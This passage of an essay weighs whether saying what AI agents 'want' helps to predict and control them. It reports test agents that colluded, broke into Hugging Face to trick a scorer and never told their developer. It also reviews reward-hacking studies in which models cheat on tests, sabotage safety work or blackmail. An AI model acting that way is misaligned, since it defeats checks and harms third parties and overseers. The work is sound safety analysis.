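where β measures how much the person minds being ahead. With 10 to divide and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and an even split is worth 5. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, and the player keeps it. An even split therefore implies a β of at least a half, and the models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people usually show in such experiments.

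When the researchers presented the same decision as an exchange of currency, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves. Telling a model to adopt the perspective of a particular kind of person had less effect. "The model wants a fair division" looks like a useful summary of the first version, but a β estimated from that version would have given a bad forecast for the currency version.

The models were even harder to describe in a task with several stages. In this task, a job seeker receives wage offers one at a time and either accepts one or waits for a better one, so the choices can be used to infer how patient the person is. The models' choices fitted this kind of description less consistently, and their apparent preferences were more fragile. A booking agent's work is much more like the job search than like dividing a sum of money once.

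Training data offers a strong alternative explanation. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' written reasoning that the models recognised famous experiments and drew on what economists had written about them. A model may offer half because it recalls that people usually offer about half, and a new description of the game may stop it from recognising the experiment. That would explain the shift towards selfishness, whereas a settled liking for fairness would have survived the new wording.

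The same problem arises with newer models. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could have this advantage just by picking the more popular option, whether or not it has humanlike wants. If 70% of people prefer the first life, a model that picks it will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So the result supports predicting that GPT-5.4 will choose what most people would choose, but it gives no reason to expect the model to pursue a long life or a good income.

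One could check whether a model's stated preference affects anything else it does. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on LessWrong, describes such an experiment. If a model really wants an outcome that it picks in paired choices, offering that outcome as a reward should improve its work, as a bonus might for a person. The experiment needs tasks on which the model could do better if it tried. Even a heavy-handed instruction made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because the models already do their best on them. It did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, so an incentive could improve them too.

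This design is better than asking more questions, because a preference that shows up only in answers about preferences is of little use for predicting what an agent will do. Lynch and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled transcripts had a similar strength, since the model's preference affected a task that wasn't about preferences.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

A goal attribution should also help to predict failures. If an agent fails because it wants the wrong thing, its failures should point in the same direction. If it fails because it loses its way, they should scatter. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured which of these happens by running models on the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

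error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The following invented figures illustrate these measures for an agent that should get Maya to Leeds at a set time. A negative number means she arrives early.

| Minutes late in four runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
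|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, −30, 30, −30 | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 40, 40, 40, −40 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.75 |

The first agent might want Maya to arrive late, but it would be odd to say that of the second, even though both have the same average squared error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, which the paper calls incoherence. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers divided the runs on a single question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were as incoherent as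 smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy.

In January 2026 they predicted from these results that future AI systems would sometimes cause something like "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They allowed for an exception if developers trained a system towards a badly specified target. Both other kinds of error might then shrink as the system improved, and consistent pursuit of the wrong target would become the main kind of error.

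The experiments support the first part of this forecast better than the second. An exam question gives a model little opportunity to pursue its own goal, so low bias on such questions is weak evidence that it has none. Varied results can also hide a consistent aim. Suppose a programming agent always tries to get credit without fixing the bug, but does so in a different way each time. Different tests will pass on each run, so the measure will show high variance. To find the aim, one would have to score the runs by whether the agent tried to cheat. But if the agent's aim is to fix the bug, the results are a reason for caution in using that aim to forecast its behaviour, because its errors become harder to predict the longer it works.

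### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an investigation on 26 August. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that the reason the agents most often wrote down was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

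Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they often recognised that the attack was wrong or lay outside their assignment. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) quotes one that wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Basu also reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous record, and that these tools sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The agents' written reasons may also leave out part of what produced their actions, as written reasons did in the experiments with planted hints.

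Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, retold the story on 29 August as the rise and fall of three secret "civilizations". He called two important agents Philip and Alexander, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Readers objected within a day, and Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

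The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading" and said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope" (quoted in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026)). His objection is fair as a warning against crediting the agents with feelings, because Patel wrote of agents being "delighted" and nothing in the record shows that they felt anything. It is much less convincing as a claim about how to predict them. Water never climbs a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side, but some of these agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others might pass later. Nobody could have predicted the attack by reading the code, since what an agent does depends on billions of learned weights and on everything in its context.

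### Who sided with whom

In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, published in Nosian Magazine, Hurley (2026) found that people within the same company disagreed about whether to describe AI in human terms. This contradicted the writer Jon Stokes's suggestion that people were following the culture of their companies, with Google treating AI as a normal technology and Anthropic humanising it. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide", while her colleague Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the technology a tool, while a researcher known as roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

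Some of the objections on Hurley's map concern responsibility and moral standing, but one is about evidence. The objection is that human terms imply more than anyone has shown. Shevlin's and roon's replies are about prediction. Shevlin thinks people who regard these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes this case at greater length in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. His argument about a group of agents is the same as Dennett's about the chess computer. The agents divided into planners and workers, helped with tasks that brought them no direct benefit, talked others into sacrifices, and sometimes argued or refused. One can say that they decided to work together towards their goals, or that their training had conditioned them to take certain actions, and Goedecke accepts that both descriptions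 fit the facts. But he argues that someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would expect much of this behaviour, while someone who thinks of them only as programs would need a separate explanation for each part of it.

### Does training explain the same facts?

The economist Christian Catalini objected that the agents had no wish to escape or to sacrifice themselves. He said they were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. This is a better alternative explanation than Seth's water example, because we can use it to make predictions. If he is right, agents rewarded for passing tests should try to pass the next one, and should try harder if training has also made them persistent.

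But "they are trying to pass the test" also attributes a goal to the agents. Catalini rejects some of the goals in Patel's story and substitutes another, which the investigation largely supports. As Cheung points out, early reports got the motive wrong. If the agents had wanted only the correct answers, they would have had little reason to continue, since within hours of making contact they could produce the answer to any of the tasks. They continued because they wanted to pass and mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers.

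The sacrifices are harder to explain this way, because an agent that wants only its own pass gains nothing by helping another agent. The agents that made them may have had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents that recruited others for such experiments often looked for ones that were running out of time. But an agent with nothing to lose still needs a reason to help, and the investigators describe a general inclination to help "peers". The agents could have picked this up from human writing about teams. They could also have learned it in training. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using such message boards during training since May, and training would have rewarded co-operation there if it helped them to score.

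Goedecke replies to such suggestions that anyone who expects a program trained on human writing to act as people do has already accepted the human-like view. For forecasting, this is true when the two accounts make the same predictions, but sometimes they differ. Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. A strong anthropomorphist might have reasoned that nobody would go to such lengths over a silly test, and so failed to predict the attack.

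Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. In a company with 1,200 employees, somebody would probably have reported a plan to break into another firm. The agents were mostly copies of a single model in very similar circumstances. That is a good reason to expect them to behave alike, and it doesn't depend on their resembling people.

Human terms are also easy to fit to behaviour afterwards. When agents volunteered to end their own runs, people called it altruism. If the agents had tried to keep running, people could have called it a survival instinct, an equally human motive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. That is no doubt true, but it is weak evidence that the language is accurate. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026)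 describes anthropomorphism as an automatic and unconscious response that even technical experts have. People would therefore find the language natural whether or not it helped them predict anything.

### Who predicted what beforehand?

A prediction is risky if it could easily have turned out to be wrong. Goedecke says that the human-like side arguably predicted co-ordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while the other side was still making fun of the idea of working agents in April 2025. The other side was clearly wrong about this, though Goedecke concedes that its mistake concerned what AI systems could do more than how human they were. The 2009 prediction was less risky than it sounds, because it had no date or probability attached and so had many years in which to come true. One would also have to count the predictions from the same side that didn't come true.

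Instrumental convergence, for example, was only partly right about this case. The agents did acquire access to computers, but several ended their own runs, whereas the theory predicts self-preservation. A sensible explanation consistent with the theory is that survival was useful only as a means to passing, and some agents could no longer pass. But hardly anyone would have predicted from the usual list of instrumental goals that agents would end their own runs.

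Christiano's 2023 suggestion that capable systems would probably want reward, or something correlated with it in training, was the most accurate. He would have been wrong if the agents had given up on the impossible tasks, told somebody that the tasks were broken, or pursued an aim unrelated to the test. Instead, they tried to get a pass they hadn't earned. He gave no date and didn't mention co-operation, but he identified the right kind of goal three years early. He did so by reasoning about training, so his forecast supports both Catalini's explanation and the practice of attributing goals.

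Hägele and colleagues also made a forecast that could have proved wrong, and they made it much closer to the event. They had called the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal less likely, and hundreds of agents working for days towards the same illegitimate end looks like exactly that. But they had also said they would expect it if the training target was badly specified, and agents that treat a pass as more important than a real solution seem to meet that condition. This case is therefore not a clear test of their main forecast.

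People who routinely talk about goals did not fully predict the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "absolutely wild" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and began her account with what had surprised her. The critics have less of a record of prediction. Seth and Catalini made their remarks after the attack, and comparing agents with water does not indicate what the agents will do next.

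The people who attributed goals made more of the risky forecasts, and their best one was about a narrow goal that training had made likely. The broader claim that agents resemble people has had no comparable test, but a developer could run one by giving agents impossible tasks in a secure copy of the same environment. The developer would tell some agents that they had already passed, and tell others that no other agent could benefit from their help. On Christiano's account, most agents in the first group should stop. If agents want to help their peers, the first group should keep working for the others, and the second group should refuse to sacrifice anything. If persistence is only a habit, neither message should make much difference. Patel, Seth and Catalini could each put a probability on these results beforehand.

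## Does saying what a system wants help to control it?

Saying what a system wants helps to control it only if this leads to a measure that a purely technical description wouldn't suggest, and the measure works. Suppose the booking agent has begun buying first-class tickets when standard fares run out, and the firm wants it to stop. An engineer who describes only this behaviour may block the first-class form. A colleague who thinks the agent wants to get Maya to the meeting at any price will expect it to order a taxi next, and will put a spending limit on the card, because the agent has to pay for any route to Leeds.

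The engineer might have limited the card anyway. Giving software only the access it needs is an old rule of computer security, and people follow it without considering what the software wants. Saying what the system wants gives the engineer another reason to look for other routes to the same outcome before deciding what to block. It also suggests leaving one route open, such as letting the system ask the manager when no ticket fits the budget.

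In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport recommends a much stricter limit without attributing any goal to the system. He thinks it's a really bad idea to let systems carry out plans written by language models, because the models' output is unpredictable, and compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Taking the card away would stop the agent from buying first-class tickets, but it would also stop it from buying cheap ones. Knowing only that the agent is "unpredictable" doesn't help the firm decide which purchases to allow.

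### Where to intervene

If the firm accepts the colleague's view of what the agent wants, it can act on that view in several places:

| Lever | What the attribution recommends | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Say that the budget matters more than Maya's attendance | The agent may give the instruction too little weight, or meet a case it doesn't cover |
| Training | Reward runs that stop at the budget, as well as runs in which Maya arrives | The agent may learn more than the intended lesson |
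| A written account of the agent's character | Explain why a considerate assistant keeps to a budget | The agent may repeat the explanation and still overspend |
| External limits | Cap the card, and don't rely on blocking one form | The cap also stops purchases that the manager would have approved |

In one case from the shutdown experiments, supposing that Gemini only wanted to finish its maths problems suggested telling it that shutdown comes first, and that instruction worked. But a programmer might have written the same instruction after noticing only that two existing instructions conflicted.

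### Training that taught more than cheating

Training is less precise than an instruction, because rewarding one behaviour can change others. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also began to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy they tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

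Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran their own version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that the expected answers were wrong. A model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising a test's inputs and returning the expected answer. The prompt hinted at these tricks, and training rewarded passing. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

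The researchers then put the models in quite different situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could expand its role by falsely claiming that a human colleague had broken the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. An automated auditor also put each model through 101 scenarios, which another AI system scored for eight kinds of bad behaviour. The overall misalignment score is the average of these eight scores and the rates of misconduct in the first two situations.

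They compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Did the models learn to cheat? | Misalignment score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model could trick | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| The same, with a prompt that called reward hacking "aligned behavior in this case" | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents approving of reward hacking, then tests that the model could trick | Yes, and sooner | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |
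| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | Lower than after cheating |

The third version used about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The documents seemed to persuade the model. Its answers favoured reward hacking, even when someone argued against it, and it rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Some of this difference existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone made it more likely to misbehave in the blackmail scenario. Leaving that scenario out didn't change the ranking.

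This one experiment compares several ways to control a model. Permitting the cheating in the prompt stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but didn't stop the cheating itself. Closing the loopholes prevented both, and developers didn't need to know what the model wanted to do it, but they can close only the loopholes that someone has found. The documents changed what the model said and made its behaviour worse.

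These results come from a single model and a single set of problems. Jose and Stastny also report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran their own replication with other models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. A developer would therefore have to test the method on their own model before relying on it.

### Motive or association?

Anthropic's researchers illustrated their explanation with Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to be as bad as people say. The explanation resembles the persona account of why training on insecure code had such wide effects. Permitting the cheating should help for the same reason that openly asking for insecure code did. Weatherby (2026) objects in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human* that the explanation treats computer programs as if they had souls.

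One can also explain the spread without any motive. Writing about cheating often mentions other misconduct, so training that makes a network more likely to produce cheating may also make it more likely to produce other misconduct. A prompt that announces the cheating makes it probable before training starts, so training has less to change. In ordinary fine-tuning, if the model gives the next token of an example a probability *p*, the training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the announcement raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls to a ninth of its former strength.

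Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*, but a motive does not explain the result of one of their experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered other questions in English, but still often used capitals. Speaking Spanish is not bad behaviour, so the prompt cannot have worked by excusing it.

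Under either explanation, the developer should close the loopholes and add a prompt if any remain. The explanations differ about which prompt to add. If the cause is association, the developer should choose the prompt that makes the model most likely to cheat before training begins. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that such prompts worked better. If the cause is motive, the developer should choose a prompt that makes the cheating innocent. But Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the spread of misconduct with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't make anything innocent. A defender of the motive account can reply that the model was playing a villain on request.

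It would help to test a prompt for which the association and motive accounts make different predictions. For example, researchers could tell the model that most systems cheat on these problems, but that cheating is dishonest and the developer forbids it. If this made cheating more likely from the start, the association account would predict less spread and the motive account would predict more.

The experiment with documents already counts somewhat against the motive account, which implies that convincing the model that cheating is harmless should help prevent wider misconduct. The model seemed convinced, but the misconduct still spread. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. They had more success creating a new link. After reading 19,000 documents that said reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that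 learned to cheat started giving more answers of that kind to ethical questions. One could reply that the first model never really believed that cheating was harmless, and the researchers themselves think the belief may have been shallow. But if so, asking a model won't tell a developer whether its motives have changed.

So far, the association account is more useful for choosing prompts, because a developer can measure how strongly a prompt encourages cheating before training starts. The character account suggests other methods, such as rewarding a model for beneficial traits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes this method, in which the rewarded traits then spread to other areas, as bad traits do.

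Whichever account is right, a good score after inoculation doesn't show that the misconduct is gone. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out fairly easily by changing the system prompt, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) says in its subtitle that common remedies can hide it "behind contextual triggers".

### Teaching a model the reasons

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. The company is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. For example, a rule against first-class tickets doesn't cover taxis, but an agent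 that had learned why the firm has a travel budget could work out that it shouldn't book an expensive taxi either.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. Jose and Stastny's results show one way such training could go wrong, which is that a model may learn to state a reason that doesn't govern its behaviour. They also cite work by OpenAI researchers, who found in March 2026 that training on documents about good behaviour helped in situations like those in the documents, but that the benefit often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. However, a large developer could probably use far more than 56,000 documents, and Anthropic's invented stories about well-behaved AIs did reduce blackmail.

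One could test whether the booking agent learned the reason by changing the facts the reason depends on. If the client is paying, an agent that keeps to the budget for the firm's sake should be willing to consider first class. An agent that has only learned to avoid the words "first class" will still refuse it, and may still order the taxi.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the old version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, while the new one puts both under "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz would prefer to keep them separate, and the distinction helps people choose a fix. Suppose an agent books trains that arrive too late. A better timetable will help if the agent is misreading the current one, but if it is looking for the lowest fare, a better timetable will help it find cheaper trains that arrive even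 later.

### Who answers for what the agent does?

Some critics object to talk of goals because they think it shifts blame from companies to their AI systems. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that it can be useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but rejects the view that no other explanation is worth pursuing. Salvaggio argues that this view leaves a company unaccountable for its system's actions, because people blame the machine and don't ask how the company designed it, and that governments then write rules for the product when they should write them for the company.

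In July, Salvaggio had made a related complaint, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), about a United Nations panel that defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio traces the same tendency through official definitions since 2019. Fortune (2026) calls human-sounding language "convenient for the technology companies". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, think such language lets those companies control the debate about regulation.

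Another objection is that the words imply more than anyone has shown. Kasirzadeh made this complaint about terms such as "suicide", and Weatherby makes a similar one about policy. Weatherby doesn't mind people saying that a dog loves them, but thinks misleading language from AI research has spread to headlines and policy recommendations and prevents rational regulation. A legislator who reads that agents "wanted to escape" may spend money on preventing escapes when the evidence shows only that the agents tried to pass a test.

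Legally, the worry about blame is weaker than it looks, because a dog's owner may have to pay for what it breaks even though the dog wants things. So even Newport's comparison allows a company to be responsible for a product that has goals. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) combine the two ideas in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. They accept that nobody yet knows how to make AI models reliably do what people intend, and they blame the summer's cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, on companies whose testing procedures failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Attributing a goal can even strengthen such a case, because a company that knows its agents look for ways round obstacles can hardly call it unforeseeable when one of them finds a way.

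Whether a court would hold the company liable depends on the law, which has gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European liability rules after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Part of the dispute is about who should be liable for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Avoiding the word "wants" wouldn't fill that gap. But Salvaggio is also concerned with what readers and politicians come to believe, and even when the legal argument is sound, a headline about a "rogue" agent can still draw attention away from the people who gave it access.

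Avoiding all talk of goals also has a drawback, because people who think of an agent as a tool may expect it to stop when its usual method fails. Salvaggio concedes something close to this, that a strict focus on design treats a language model as completely predictable. The firm that blocked the first-class form and forgot about taxis made this sort of mistake. Salvaggio suggests using both kinds of explanation, asking what the agent is trying to do and what its designers were trying to get it to do. That seems right, since the first question helps to find the routes that need blocking and the second identifies who should have blocked them.

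### Rewording one sentence

One way to keep the predictive value of "wants" without its other implications is to say which of Dennett's stances an explanation takes, as *Making the "stance" explicit* recommends. This guards against two opposite mistakes. The first is to say that "GPT is just a text predictor", which is correct about what developers first trained the system to do, but the word "just" implies that no other description could be useful. The second is to say that an agent wants reward when the only evidence is that its developers trained it with rewards.

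Suppose the colleague's report says, "The agent wants Maya at the meeting, whatever it costs." Here are three ways to rewrite it, with invented figures in the last:

| Remedy | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|
| Name the stance | Taking the intentional stance, we can best predict the agent's bookings by supposing that it wants Maya at the meeting and doesn't care about the cost. |
| Add "quasi-" | The agent has a quasi-desire for Maya to be at the meeting, whatever it costs. |
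| State the behaviour and its conditions | When no fare under £80 was left, the agent paid more in 18 of 20 trials. When the meeting moved online, it bought nothing in any of 20 trials. |

If a writer names the stance, readers know that the claim is about prediction, and they still expect the taxi. But the wording is too long to repeat in every sentence, and most writers will soon go back to "wants". The prefix is short enough to use every time, and it lets writers avoid the question of whether the desire is real. However, readers who don't know Chalmers's definition won't learn from it what the agent does or when.

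The last version gives evidence that anyone can check. It also corrects the original, where "whatever it costs" goes far beyond what trials with a few expensive tickets could show. But it doesn't mention taxis, so a reader who wants to know what the agent will do after someone blocks the form has to work out a goal from the two results, and may not think to do that. For a safety report, it would be best to give the trials first and then the prediction: "We therefore expect it to try other ways of getting her there, including expensive ones."

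None of these versions mentions the firm, so none of them meets Salvaggio's objection. Meeting it takes another sentence with a person or a company as its subject, such as "The firm gave the agent a card with no spending limit and didn't tell it about the budget."
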